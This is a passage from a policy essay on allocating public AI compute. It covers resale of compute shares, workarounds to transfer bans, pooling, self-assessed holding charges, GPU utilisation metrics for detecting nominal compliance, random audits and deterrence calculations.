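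Zhu doesn't discuss resale, but part of Zhu's argument depends on people not selling their compute. Critics of a universal basic income worry that free money makes people less willing to work. Zhu replies that free compute would encourage people to learn and build things, because it benefits them only when they use it. If they could sell it, they would benefit without using it. Limiting the compute to AI research wouldn't prevent sales, since the most eager buyers would be AI developers, who do that research.

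In May 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wondered whether everyone might get a slice of the capacity of GPT-7, a hypothetical future model, and said "they can use it, they can resell it, they can donate it" to cancer research (TechSpot). In July 2025, he described a similar idea to the podcaster Theo Von, in which a share of the world's AI output, measured in tokens, would be divided equally among everyone, and people could sell their part or pool it with other people's.

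According to Rydon's *Why ‘Universal Basic Compute’ Is a Solution to Economic Inequality*, Altman presents universal basic compute as a form of ownership, in which people "own part of the productivity". But a slice of a model's capacity gives its holder no control over the chips or the model. Rydon, who co-founded a company that rents out GPUs belonging to many owners, thinks networks of such GPUs could supply universal compute. His article repeats the idea that people could resell their share but doesn't consider who would buy it.

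A rough calculation shows how much resale could change. Suppose a scheme gives 40% of the world's compute to everyone equally and leaves 60% with its present owners, in the same proportions as now. Billions of tiny shares add almost nothing to the HHI. Using the upper estimate of 0.16 for today's owners, the index falls to:

0.6² × 0.16 = 0.058

If people then sell half of their compute to those owners in proportion to size, it rises to:

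0.8² × 0.16 = 0.102

If they sell everything, it returns to 0.16. They would still have the money, so the scheme would in effect become a basic income paid in compute.

It would also matter a great deal whether people could sell future years' compute or only the current year's. Someone who sells one year's share can change their mind when they get the next one, but someone who sells ten years' worth can't. Poor people would be the most likely to sell future years, because they need money soonest. If a share is worth $100 at the end of each year for ten years, a company that discounts the future at 8% a year would value it at $671, while a person with urgent debts who discounts at 30% would value it at only $309. Both would accept a price of $400, and the company would then have that person's compute for a decade.

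A programme could therefore allow people to sell compute for the current month or year but refuse to enforce sales of compute for later periods. This gives them cash when they need it and lets them decide again each period whether to sell.

### Ways around a sale ban

A developer can use a laboratory's 64 chips in many ways without buying them. The simplest is a lease, under which the developer pays a monthly fee and runs its own jobs. Most transfer limits cover leases, and a data centre can often detect a lease because the jobs run under an account that isn't the laboratory's.

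An exclusive service contract is harder to detect. The laboratory keeps the chips and its own staff run them, but it trains only the developer's models and hands over the finished models. Korea's open call bans work for outside clients. This rules out exclusive service contracts, but also the ordinary contract work that many small companies rely on for income. A less drastic rule would limit the share of a recipient's chip-hours that could go to any one client.

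In a pledge, the laboratory borrows from the developer and offers its allocation as security. If the loan is too large to repay, both sides know from the start that the developer will end up with the chips. The Russian government used a similar arrangement in 1995, when parliament had restricted sales of oil companies. It borrowed from banks against shares in some of the country's most valuable companies. When it didn't repay, the banks sold the shares, often to firms they had links to.

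An option lets a developer pay an allocation holder now for the right to buy the holder's chips once a resale ban ends. Bans with a known end date encourage such deals, as do rules that let a holder gain full title early, as homesteaders could by paying for their land under commutation. An option on a distant date is worth little because chips lose most of their value within a few years. It is worth more if the programme usually renews allocations, because the developer also gets a place in the next round.

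The developer could also buy the company that holds the allocation. Airlines have acquired airport slots this way, as easyJet did when it bought GB Airways. A transfer limit therefore needs to treat a change in control of the holder as a transfer.

A list of forbidden contracts will always leave some out. A programme can cover more of them with a general rule that treats any agreement as a transfer if it gives someone else most of the benefit of the chips. This rule is close to the common-control test, and the same evidence would serve for both. If the only penalty is losing chips that it wasn't using, a laboratory has little to fear, so the programme should also recover whatever the laboratory was paid.

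### When pooling helps small users

In pooling, several holders share their allocations, usually without a sale. A ban on transfers often prohibits pooling too, even though it can help small users.

First, pooling lets laboratories do work that is too big for any of them alone. If eight laboratories each have 16 chips for eight weeks, they can instead take turns using all 128 chips for one week each. Each laboratory still gets the same number of chip-weeks, but a model that needs 128 chips at once becomes possible.

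Second, pooling reduces idle time, because the laboratories rarely all need their chips at the same moment. Suppose each of the eight needs its 16 chips 40% of the time, independently of the others. This is close to the 42% of chips in use at Korean universities. A pool of 80 chips (5 × 16) would then be enough about 95% of the time, because no more than five laboratories would need chips at once. The programme could give the other 48 chips to someone else. The saving would be smaller if the laboratories had the same deadlines, as researchers who submit papers to the same conferences do.

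The pool's effect on concentration depends on who chooses its jobs. If each laboratory still chooses its own jobs and the pool only schedules them, the programme can treat the members as separate holders. If the pool's manager chooses the jobs, as the managers of Russia's voucher funds chose where the vouchers went, the programme should count the pool towards the cap as one holder with 128 chips.

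A large member can also take over a pool without anyone intending it. If a company with 128 chips joins the eight laboratories and uses whatever is free, it will use most of their idle time, and they will seldom be able to use its chips because the company keeps its own chips busy. A pool can avoid this by admitting only small holders or by recording what each member lends and borrows. Members should also be able to leave with the chips they brought.

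Since 2004, some small fishing communities in Alaska have been able to pool their resources and buy halibut quota through non-profit organisations, which can lease it to residents. The quota stays with the village when a fisher retires, so the village doesn't gradually lose it through individual sales. But the organisations have to raise the money to buy quota at market prices, and few have managed to buy much.

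### Standardised trading in compute

Most compute contracts today are private deals whose terms vary too much for easy resale, but that may change. In August 2026, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, asked the public how it should oversee contracts based on the price of compute. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) covers futures, which fix the price of something in advance. These might be based on an hour's rental of an Nvidia B200 or a stated volume of tokens.

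The CFTC expects most of these contracts to be settled in cash at first. For example, a start-up that will need 100,000 GPU-hours in six months could buy futures at $3 an hour. If the price then rises to $4, the contract pays the start-up $100,000, which covers the extra rent. But the start-up gets no GPU time from the contract and still has to find a supplier, which was difficult in 2026 even for companies that could pay.

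A limit on transfers doesn't need to cover cash-settled compute futures, because no compute changes hands. But physically settled futures require the seller to deliver GPU-hours. If recipients of public compute could deliver their allocations through an exchange, the hours would go to whoever held the contracts when they expired, and the programme would have to find out from the exchange who that was.

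A standard contract requires a standard product, which would remove much of what slows resale. Buyers could collect thousands of small allocations without inspecting each one. But a reliable public price would also help inspectors. If GPU-hours trade at $3 and a developer pays a laboratory exactly $3 an hour for "research services", the payment looks like rent for compute.

Such a price may not exist for some time. The CFTC's preliminary view is that the market is fragmented, most prices are private, and compute isn't yet interchangeable enough to resemble an ordinary commodity. It also worries that dominant suppliers could manipulate prices, and asks, for instance, how to stop a cloud company from moving a price index by changing its advertised rates or shifting capacity between trading venues.

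Standard contracts could make a supervised resale market for public compute allocations practical. A programme could run an exchange on which recipients sell GPU-hours for the coming month to other registered users. It would check each purchase against a cap before approving it, as Alaska's fisheries regulator does with quota. If no buyer could hold more than 5% of the programme's compute, including what it had been granted, resale could never push the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of concentration, above 0.05. The cap would not limit how much compute a developer could rent from private cloud companies.

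## Holding charges in place of proof of use

Holders that can resell spare compute lose money by leaving it idle. A holding charge gives holders a similar reason to part with spare compute even if resale is banned. The holder pays a set amount for every chip it keeps, whether or not the chip is in use, and stops paying when it returns the chip. Officials only have to check that the holder has paid.

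Suppose a programme charges $500 a month per chip. A laboratory that expects only $300 worth of use from a chip each month saves $200 by returning it. Running useless jobs wouldn't help the laboratory, because the charge doesn't depend on use.

A charge also applies to idle chips that a use requirement would miss. The firm that could leave 320 of its 1,600 chips idle and still pass a 70% threshold would pay $160,000 a month for those 320. But the charge has to be high enough to change what holders do, unlike Korea's.

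### US mining claims

The United States replaced a use requirement with a holding charge for mining claims. Under the Mining Law of 1872, a prospector who found valuable minerals on federal land could claim about 20 acres and sell the minerals without paying the government. To keep the claim, the holder had to do $100 worth of work on it each year. That was about 25 days of labour in 1872 but about one day by the time of GAO's *The Mining Law of 1872 Needs Revision* (1989).

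Holders reported the work in a yearly affidavit. GAO read 100 affidavits with the help of a government minerals examiner and found that much of the work, such as mending fences and picking up litter, did nothing to help develop a mine. Many holders reported work they had never done. Officials couldn't easily tell, because even a real geological survey may leave no trace. Officials received more than 600,000 affidavits a year, covering about 1.2 million claims, and rarely checked them. Even if they got a claim cancelled, its holder could immediately file a new one on the same spot.

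Some claim holders damaged the land to make it look as if they had worked on it. One in Laughlin, Nevada, told GAO that bulldozer scrapes on the claim served only to meet the work requirement. Running GPU Burn on idle chips would similarly make them look used. Mining companies also held hundreds of claims they weren't mining, in the hope that mineral prices would rise.

GAO recommended replacing the work with an annual fee. Congress adopted one in October 1992, according to a note in the U.S. Code. The fee was $100 per claim in the 2002 edition of the Code.

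The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 1988 that a fee of $1,000 per claim would raise about $75 million a year. That implies fees paid on 75,000 claims, or about 6% of the 1.2 million, so the office seems to have expected holders to give up nearly all the rest. The later fee was only a tenth as high, so this forecast can't show how many claims it eliminated. Before the fee, the government was already removing more than 125,000 abandoned claims a year because their holders hadn't filed the paperwork. Counting all the claims that disappeared after 1992 would therefore overstate the fee's effect.

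Under the U.S. Code's *30 USC 28f*, small miners can still do the work instead of paying the fee if they and all related parties hold no more than 10 claims in total. If related parties weren't counted, someone with 100 claims could avoid $10,000 a year in fees by dividing the claims among ten companies. The exception spares small miners a cash payment but brings back the problem of proof. Geological surveys still count as work, according to the Bureau of Land Management's guidance, *Annual Maintenance and Assessment*.

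GAO also warned that a fee might lead holders to buy their claims outright. At the time, a holder who had spent $500 developing a deposit and could prove it was worth mining could buy the land for $2.50 or $5 an acre, so twenty acres cost $50 or $100, no more than one year's fee. Holders could escape a charge on compute just as easily if they could cheaply turn an allocation into ownership.

### Prices named by the holder

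To set a charge, officials need some idea of what an allocation is worth. In 1965 the economist Arnold Harberger proposed a property tax based on owners' own valuations. Each owner names a price, pays a percentage of it in tax and has to sell to anyone who offers that price. An owner can reduce the tax by naming a lower price, but doing so raises the risk of losing the property.

Harberger wanted his rule to raise revenue. Weyl and Zhang (2016), in *Ownership of the Means of Production*, proposed using it to move assets to people who value them more. In a Cato Institute article written with the auction theorist Paul Milgrom, they call the result a depreciating licence. The holder in effect buys back a fraction of the licence from the government each period.

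Suppose a holder values its allocation at v and names a price p. It pays a fraction t of that price, whether or not it sells. One buyer comes along, whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the chance that the buyer accepts is 1 − p. The holder's expected gain is:

p(1 − p) + vp − tp

The first term is the expected income from a sale, the second is the value of keeping the allocation if nobody buys it, and the third is the charge. The gain is greatest when 1 − 2p + v − t = 0, which gives:

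p = (1 + v − t) / 2

With no charge, a holder who values an allocation at 0.6 sets a price of 0.8. Buyers with values between 0.6 and 0.8 then don't buy it, even though they value it more than the holder does. With a 40% charge, the holder sets a price of 0.6, and any of those buyers can buy it.

| Holder's value | Price with no charge | Price with a 20% charge | Price with a 40% charge |
|---|---|---|---|
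| 0 (no use for it) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Under a 40% charge, the chance that a holder with no use for the allocation will sell it rises from 50% to 70%. The holder's expected gain falls from 0.25 to 0.09 but stays above zero, so a speculator would still rather wait for a buyer than hand the allocation back.

The same rate is too high for the holder with a value of 0.9, who names 0.75 to save on the charge and may lose the allocation to someone who values it at 0.8. Weyl and Zhang prove that a holder names its true value only when the rate equals the chance of a sale, which differs between holders. They suggest a rate of about half the share of assets that normally change hands in a year, or roughly 2.5% a year for a wide range of assets. Posner and Weyl (2017), in *Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly*, favour 5–10% for most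 assets. Neither estimate is based on compute.

*Depreciating Licenses* (Weyl and Zhang, 2021) replaces the named price with regular auctions. Suppose a licence depreciates by 20% per round and the second-highest bid is $1 million. If the current holder bid the most, it pays the government $200,000 and keeps the licence. If a rival bid the most, the rival pays $800,000 to the old holder and $200,000 to the government.

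In this version, holders never bid below their own value. With a 40% rate and one rival, the holder with a value of 0.9 bids about 0.94, and the one with a value of 0.6 bids 0.75. The auction is therefore safer if officials set the rate too high, but it puts less pressure on holders to give up their holdings.

Both versions are meant to stop holders from holding out for high prices, which is less of a problem for compute than for land because buyers can often find another supplier. Posner and Weyl recommend low rates for assets with many close substitutes. For ordinary chips, a programme could simply charge a percentage of the current rental price rather than a fixed sum, which would soon be out of date because rental prices change quickly.

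### Forced sales and specialised work

A team may spend months adapting its software to a cluster and then lose the cluster to a buyer who pays the named price. Critics of forced sale can argue that teams will therefore avoid such work. How serious this problem is depends on whether the work also makes the cluster more valuable to other users.

Where holders can invest to improve an asset, a holding charge discourages them from doing so. In Posner and Weyl's example, an owner can spend $75,000 on an improvement that adds $100,000 to an asset's value for everyone. A 30% charge leaves the owner only $70,000 of the gain, which is less than the improvement costs, while a 10% charge leaves $90,000, enough to make it worthwhile. Slow returns make the problem worse. In the auction version, a holder facing 10% depreciation per round keeps 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the value of an improvement that pays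 off three rounds later.

Specialised work differs because it is useful only to the holder. Weyl and Zhang replied in 2016 that forced sale reduces such work by the right amount. Suppose a team has a 30% chance of losing its chips, and tuning its code would be worth $100,000 if it keeps them. The expected benefit is $70,000, both to the team and to society, since a buyer would have no use for the tuned code. If the tuning costs $75,000, the team is right not to do it.

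This reply assumes a fixed chance of losing the chips, but a badly chosen rate can make that chance too high. Under the 40% charge, a holder whose specialised work raises its value from 0.6 to 0.8 raises its price only from 0.6 to 0.7, so a buyer can take the chips for less than they are worth to the holder. The objection is therefore strongest when rates are high, and Weyl and Zhang recommend low rates partly to protect investment.

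Owners might also name low prices and then damage their assets to deter buyers. A compute holder could, for example, make its cluster hard to use with anyone else's software. Weyl and Zhang answer that, at the rates they recommend, most owners would gain more from selling at a good price than from saving on the charge. That may not be true of a developer that mainly wants to keep compute away from rivals.

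Rates can also change over time. Weyl and Zhang (2021) suggest low early rates for assets that need a lot of investment at the start. A compute programme could similarly suspend forced sales during a training run with a fixed end date.

### Holders with more money

A charge moves compute from holders that won't pay to those that will. A university laboratory may do work of great public value and still be unable to pay as much as a company with a mediocre product. In Weyl and Zhang's models, the best user is whoever is willing to pay the most.

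Charges may not get rich holders to release idle chips. Companies that rent GPUs on long contracts already pay the full market price, and many still seem to leave chips idle as insurance against a shortage.

Forced sale could speed up concentration. Posner and Weyl count it as an advantage that a property developer could look up the price of every plot in an area and buy them all without alerting the owners. An AI developer could buy up a hundred small allocations the same way, and the holders would have to sell at the prices they had named. A programme with this rule would therefore need a cap on how much any one buyer may hold.

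Holders could also price out small buyers by combining their chips into large lots. Posner and Weyl would let owners list things that belong together as a single item, such as the three panels of a painting. This makes sense for 128 connected chips, but a firm could list all 1,600 of its chips as one item, which no small laboratory could afford. Posner and Weyl expect owners to avoid unnecessary bundles because these reduce the chance of a sale. A firm that doesn't want to sell has no reason to avoid them, so the programme would need to limit the size of each lot.

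### Rates that rise with a holder's share

One way to make a charge work against concentration is to raise the rate as a holder grows. (Posner and Weyl vary theirs by type of asset instead.) Suppose a programme has 1,000 chips and charges $20 a month per chip for each percentage point of the total that a holder has. A holder with 10 chips, or 1%, pays $20 per chip, while one with 400 chips, or 40%, pays $800 per chip:

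10 × $20 = $200

400 × $800 = $320,000

Because the rate applies to all of a holder's chips, one more chip would cost the small holder $42 a month and the large one $1,602. The large holder has a strong reason to stop growing only if another chip is worth less to it than $1,602 a month. Unlike a cap, the charge sets no upper limit for a holder with enough money.

Under this schedule, each holder's bill is proportional to the square of its share. Total revenue is therefore $2 million a month times the HHI, so it rises with concentration.

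Splitting a holding lowers the bill just as it lowers the HHI. If the large holder divides its 400 chips among ten affiliates, each has 4% and pays $80 per chip:

10 × 40 × $80 = $32,000

Under a rising rate, a holder that splits 400 chips among ten names saves $288,000 a month without giving up any chips. A flat charge doesn't reward splitting, because the total is the same under one name or ten. A programme with a rising rate therefore has to add up the holdings of affiliates before billing, as the mining law does with related parties.

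### Equal payouts

The other correction is to keep the charge flat and share out the revenue. Posner and Weyl suggest using the revenue from their proposed charge to fund a universal basic income, among other options. In a compute programme, the money could go to the holders in equal shares.

Suppose ten holders share 1,000 chips at a flat $500 a month each. The programme collects $500,000 and pays every holder $50,000:

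| Chips held | Charge | Payout | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | $200,000 | $50,000 | Pays $150,000 |
| 100 | $50,000 | $50,000 | Pays nothing |
| 16 | $8,000 | $50,000 | Receives $42,000 |

In effect, every holder gets an average allocation free, pays for anything above it and earns money for taking less. A laboratory with little money can then afford to keep its chips. It still has a reason to return idle ones, because each chip it returns saves it $500 if another holder takes the chip and pays the charge.

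The payout spreads money rather than compute, so if the small holders save it or spend it on salaries, the largest holder may keep all its chips and the HHI won't change. Equal payouts also reward a holder for splitting into several companies, which a flat charge alone does not. If the holder with 400 chips registers as five companies, there are 14 holders, and it collects 5 × $500,000 / 14, or about $179,000 a month, instead of $50,000. Paying residents instead of registered holders would remove that incentive, but laboratories would then lose the money that helps them keep their chips.

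## Detecting compliance in name only on AI hardware

A flat holding charge doesn't require officials to check what the chips do, but most other conditions do. To enforce a cap, officials have to know who controls each allocation, and to enforce a use requirement, they have to know what ran on the chips. In both cases a holder may comply in name only, meeting the wording of the condition while defeating its purpose.

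### What an allocating body can observe

Officials can observe up to seven things about an allocation, and each leaves something open:

| Observation | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours assigned | The recipient could use the chips | Whether anyone did |
| Chip-hours busy | Some program was running | How much of each chip it used |
| Computation completed | The chips did a certain amount of arithmetic | Whether anyone needed the results |
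| Type of work | The job was, for example, training a model | Whether the job was necessary, and for whom |
| User identity | Whose account started the job | Who told that person to run it |
| Location | Where the chips are | Where the people using them are |
| Output | A model or a set of results exists | Who else has a copy |

A government that runs the data centre can record most of this itself. If private companies supply the chips, as in India, officials depend on the suppliers' records. A supplier that earns money from assigned chips has little reason to report that they are idle.

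Officials also depend on what users say about themselves. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a US export rule of November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence before supplying chips to overseas data centres that give Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. The rule covers companies whose ultimate parent is Chinese, and intermediaries that knowingly serve them. It treats any data centre that won't answer questions about its customers as a possible violator. The rule is meant to keep compute from China, but a compute programme could similarly suspend recipients that won't say whom they work for.

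Traffic between chips can also reveal compliance in name only. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists memory, operations per second and connections between devices as things inspectors can measure. Chips training the same model exchange data constantly. If the chips of ten supposedly independent recipients do this with each other, either the recipients have pooled their allocations or they are working for the same developer.

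### How a chip can be busy and do little

An H100 contains 132 small processors that work in parallel. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool reports the percentage of time that at least one program is running anywhere on the chip, according to *Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper* (2025). A program that keeps a single processor running all month therefore produces a 100% reading while using less than 1% (1/132) of the chip's arithmetic capacity. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that the reading can also be high while a program is stalled or waiting for data from memory.

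It therefore helps to separate three measures:

- Occupancy is the share of available time for which a chip is assigned to a job.
- Utilisation is the share of allocated capacity that is measured as busy, which usually means the share of time in which any program is running.
- The share of peak arithmetic is the number of operations a chip performs, divided by the most it could perform in the same time.

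Suppose a chip is available for 720 hours in a month. Jobs hold it for 648 of those hours (90% occupancy), programs run on it for 432 (60% utilisation), and it does as much arithmetic as it could have done in 144 hours at full speed (20% of peak arithmetic). A recipient could truthfully report any of these percentages as the chip's rate of use, so a use requirement has to specify which one it means.

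A metric's name alone may not be enough to show what it measures. "Occupancy" can mean that a job holds the chip, but chip engineers also use the word for something unrelated, the number of groups of calculations in progress on a processor. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) warns that similar-sounding figures are calculated from different totals. For example, a program that runs 33 of an H100's 132 processors at 60% of their peak achieves 60% of peak per active processor but only 15% for the whole chip (60% × 33 / 132). Casper, Bailey and Schreier argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that ambiguities in how companies count compute create loopholes in laws that rely on compute thresholds.

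### Measuring arithmetic on the chip

The share of peak arithmetic is the hardest of the three measures to inflate by accident. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a paper by Nvidia engineers, estimate it from two readings on the chip itself. One is the share of clock cycles in which the chip's matrix-multiplication units are active. The other is the clock speed, which varies with power and temperature:

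share of peak ≈ share of cycles active × (clock speed / maximum clock speed)

If the units are active in 30% of cycles and the chip runs at 1,525 MHz out of a possible 1,830, it achieves about 25% of its peak.

Taking readings directly from the chips requires no access to the user's code, and it catches errors in what users report. In one job on 288 chips, the software miscounted operations and reported 54% of peak, while the chips' own readings showed about 26%.

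AI chips often run far below their peak even when nobody is cheating. Training on a group of Nvidia's internal clusters averaged about 20% of peak over two weeks, while the engineers consider 35–50% healthy. One team had left a debugging setting on, so its 256 chips spent most of each training step waiting. Turning the setting off raised their share of peak 2.5-fold.

Legitimate jobs also vary too much for a single threshold to work. Pedersen and colleagues compared 608 training jobs run by one research group. The reported average was 35% of peak for jobs on 1,024 chips but only 12% for jobs on 1,536 chips. A programme that required 20% would have penalised the jobs on 1,536 chips, although they were training real models.

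High figures don't prove useful work either, because the chip counts all arithmetic. One video model's training run measured 34% by the chips' readings but 26% by its software's count, because it repeated some calculations to save memory. This repetition was sensible, but the chip would count pointless repetition the same way. A stress test such as GPU Burn, which Korea bans as artificial load, could easily produce higher figures than a real training run.

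Utilisation has similar problems. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and then learns from the results, and the chips used for one phase often sit idle until the other finishes. *Google Cloud time-slices accelerators for RL training* (Tarre, 2026) reports that chips doing this work were busy only about 40% of the time in Google Cloud's early tests. Letting separate jobs take turns on the same chips raised this to 70%. Under a 70% use requirement, those jobs would have failed before the change and just passed after it. A small laboratory may have only one job to run, so a programme could do more good by pairing laboratories on shared chips than by threatening them with forfeiture.

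Officials can learn more by comparing the arithmetic with the output. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a laboratory runs 16 of them for 720 hours at 25% of peak, they complete:

16 × 720 × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.25 ≈ 10²² operations

By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per token of text for each of the model's parameters (the numbers that make it up). The laboratory could therefore have trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 240 billion tokens. If it can show only a model that needed a hundredth of that computation, an inspector should ask what else ran on the chips. There may be an innocent explanation, since most research involves failed experiments, but a team that ran them should have records.

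### Squatting at Ai2

Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, published in October 2026, shows how these measures work in practice. Ai2 is a non-profit AI laboratory where about 150 researchers share thousands of GPUs. At any moment, they are requesting two to three times as many GPUs as are available.

Ai2 tracks four things: how often the hardware is healthy, how much of that time a job holds it (occupancy), how often the most valuable jobs get it (impact), and how much of the GPUs' capacity each job uses while it runs (utilisation). A cluster can do well on occupancy and badly on the rest. Some researchers "squatted" on GPUs by running idle jobs that they could connect to later. Ai2 also let researchers set the priority of their own jobs, and eventually every scheduled job had high priority.

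These users had an understandable reason to park jobs, since they needed to fix faulty programs quickly and new jobs took too long to start. A compute programme with the same problem might do better to keep a few chips free for short tests than to search for parked jobs.

Rewarding high utilisation can encourage users to inflate it. Ai2 repeats a story from a 2011 paper by Ghodsi and colleagues about a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who could guarantee to keep them busy. Users added infinite loops to their code to keep utilisation high.

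Ai2 first tried giving important projects their own GPUs, but these sat idle whenever a team wasn't ready to run anything. It now gives each project a budget of GPU time. Managers decide in advance how to divide the time among their projects and researchers, and the scheduler uses those budgets to choose between jobs as they arrive. A job that holds GPUs without using them presumably still uses up its owner's budget, which gives researchers a reason to stop it.

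Government programmes could copy Ai2's budgets more easily than they could reproduce the position of its managers. Those managers know the projects and work for the same organisation as the researchers, whereas officials have to choose among applicants they don't know, who may profit from misleading them.

### Logging work by purpose

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to check what a whole company uses its compute for. It has four steps:

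1. The company logs every job it runs, with the chip-hours, the user, the type of chip, and the model, code or data involved. If an AI agent started the job, the log identifies the agent.
2. The company converts the chip-hours to a common unit and separates work that could make its AI more capable from work that couldn't. Both AI systems and people do the sorting. It also estimates how much compute was idle, including spares and new equipment not yet in use.
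3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It also describes about 30 projects from the group that supposedly doesn't advance capabilities, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used.
4. An independent auditor checks the published figures.

In their example, a company spends 64% of its compute on research that advances capabilities and 19% on serving customers, while 7% is idle.

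Dean and Larsen designed this log to verify that companies had slowed AI development by moving compute out of research. It doesn't measure how widely compute is spread, so a company could pass every audit while holding most of a country's chips. A programme that used such a log to limit concentration would also have to record who paid for each job and who received the result. Otherwise Harbour Compute, the hypothetical front for a foreign developer, could accurately log all its jobs under the names of its own staff, and the developer would not appear in the log.

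Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even then, though this figure is an estimate, not a test result. If that means 6% of a company's compute, about one chip could go unaccounted for at a laboratory with 16, but 600 could at a project with 10,000, enough for 37 of Korea's smallest allocations.

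### Random checks

Auditors can't examine every job, but a small random sample can find large-scale misuse. Suppose an auditor draws 30 jobs at random in proportion to their chip-hours, and a recipient has misdescribed jobs that used 5% of its compute. The chance that at least one of them is in the sample is:

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%

The chance of catching the recipient is 96% if it has misdescribed 10% of its compute, but only 26% if it has misdescribed 1%. The auditor also has to recognise the problem. If it does so only half the time, the chance of catching a recipient that has misdescribed 5% of its compute falls from 79% to 53%.

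If the programme samples by chip-hours, a holder with 128 chips is eight times as likely to be checked as one with 16. This puts most of the burden on large holders, whose misuse does the most harm. A developer with many small front holders would also benefit, because each is less likely to be checked, unless the programme adds their chips together before it draws the sample.

Random checks only work if a suspicious result leads to a proper inspection before any penalty. Suppose 10 of a programme's 200 recipients are cheating, and an automatic test flags 90% of cheats and 10% of honest recipients. It would flag nine cheats and 19 honest recipients, so about two-thirds of those flagged would have done nothing wrong.

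### When cheating pays

Cheating doesn't pay for a holder that cares only about money when:

probability of detection × penalty > gain

Suppose a developer uses a front holder to get the maximum of 128 chips under Korea's open call for six months. The subsidy is worth about 755 million won a month, so the gain is 4.53 billion won. The penalty needed to deter the developer depends heavily on its chance of getting caught:

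| Probability of detection | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 45.3 billion won |
| 25% | 18.1 billion won |
| 50% | 9.1 billion won |
| 90% | 5.0 billion won |

Under Korea's guide, recipients risk losing their prepaid charge, which for 128 chips is at most 614 million won over six months. That loss alone wouldn't deter a developer that was certain to be caught on the last day. Immediate suspension is more useful because it reduces the developer's gain. If officials discover the front holder after a month, the developer has gained only 755 million won. Exclusion from later rounds would hurt a real start-up badly, but a developer can find another front holder.

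Raising the fine isn't enough on its own, because a front holder with no assets can't pay 45 billion won. The programme also has to be able to fine the developer behind the front holder, and it can identify that developer with the tests of control it uses for caps. The programme could also grant less to each recipient. A front holder with 16 chips would bring in about 566 million won over six months, an eighth as much, so the developer would need eight of them to get the same total.

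Mistakes weaken deterrence as well. If honest holders face a probability q of wrongful punishment and cheats face a probability p of detection, honesty pays better only when:

(p − q) × penalty > gain

With p at 50% and q at 10%, the penalty in the Korean example has to exceed 11.3 billion won instead of 9.1 billion. Better evidence therefore deters cheating even if it doesn't catch more cheats.

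Employees can be better placed than auditors to notice a false description. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that if penalties are harsh, interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough to verify how AI companies divide their compute, although it still favors auditors with nearly the access of employees. If each person who knows about a scheme has a 5% chance of reporting it in a year, a scheme known to 20 people has a 64% chance of being reported that year, while one known to two people has a 10% chance. Whistleblowers are therefore more likely to expose a scheme involving a large company's research department than a front holder run by a lawyer and one engineer.

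A public register lets outsiders help detect compliance in name only. Researchers could investigate where African internet addresses were being used because registries publish who holds them. A compute programme could publish each recipient's allocation, owners, main lender and largest client, with a short description of the project. An unsuccessful applicant might notice that three recipients share an office or that a "university project" is identical to a company's product. Rivals may also make false accusations, so the register can help guide inspections but can't replace them.

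### The costs of checking

Detailed logs expose confidential research, because a competitor could learn a lot about what works from the names of datasets, the sizes of models and the order of experiments. In debates about slowing AI internationally, sceptics argue that countries would refuse monitoring that might leak trade secrets, and that technology to prevent such leaks isn't robust enough yet (AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*). Monitoring is easier in a national programme, because recipients have asked for public chips and can accept an auditor as a condition of getting them. The programme can also collect only the chips' own readings from most recipients and ask for logs when something looks wrong. An auditor who sees the logs should not be working for a rival.

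Checks also cost small holders more per chip. Suppose answering an audit takes 20 million won of staff time regardless of allocation size. A laboratory with 16 chips would pay 1.25 million won per chip, more than the 800,000 won a company pays each month to keep one. A company with 128 chips would pay about 156,000 won per chip.

Some laboratories would rather do without the subsidy than be monitored. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models a related problem with access to AI in general, in which policies that change the relative cost of monitored access can backfire by speeding up uncontrolled spread. The laboratories that left a compute programme would tend to be small, so the remaining chips would be in fewer hands. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues test new AI rules partly by whether they would create a regulatory system likely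 to concentrate power in a few companies. Automatic readings for everyone and full audits mainly for large holders would come closer to passing that test.

Officials end up judging which work is worthwhile, and this is the hardest drawback to reduce. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to struggle even to tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable, because companies know far more about their own work and most research contributes to both. It also warns that a government could more easily use rules based on judgement against a company it dislikes than a numerical limit that applies equally to all.

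The project's alternative is to make companies publish the code and results of their safety research. A company that secretly used the compute meant for this research to improve its products would bear the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. This would also make using a front holder much less attractive, because the developer behind it would have no exclusive right to the results. But researchers might leave their best methods out of work they have to publish, so the project suggests starting with about 5% of a company's compute and allowing some exceptions.

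Publication suits universities better than start-ups, which may have nothing to sell once their code is public. For start-ups, officials could ask who chose each job and who received the result. These questions are still difficult, but they have factual answers and don't require officials to judge whether an experiment was worth running.

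## Applying the rules to privately held compute

A programme that allocates public chips can require recipients to say who chose each job, because they accept its terms when they apply. Companies that buy their own chips have accepted no such terms, and they own nearly all of the world's AI compute.

Korea's programme gives a sense of the difference in size. It treats one B200 as about equal to two H200s, and an H200 has the same peak speed as an H100. The 10,104 chips in its 2025 budget therefore come to:

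7,848 × 2 + 2,256 = 17,952 H100-equivalents

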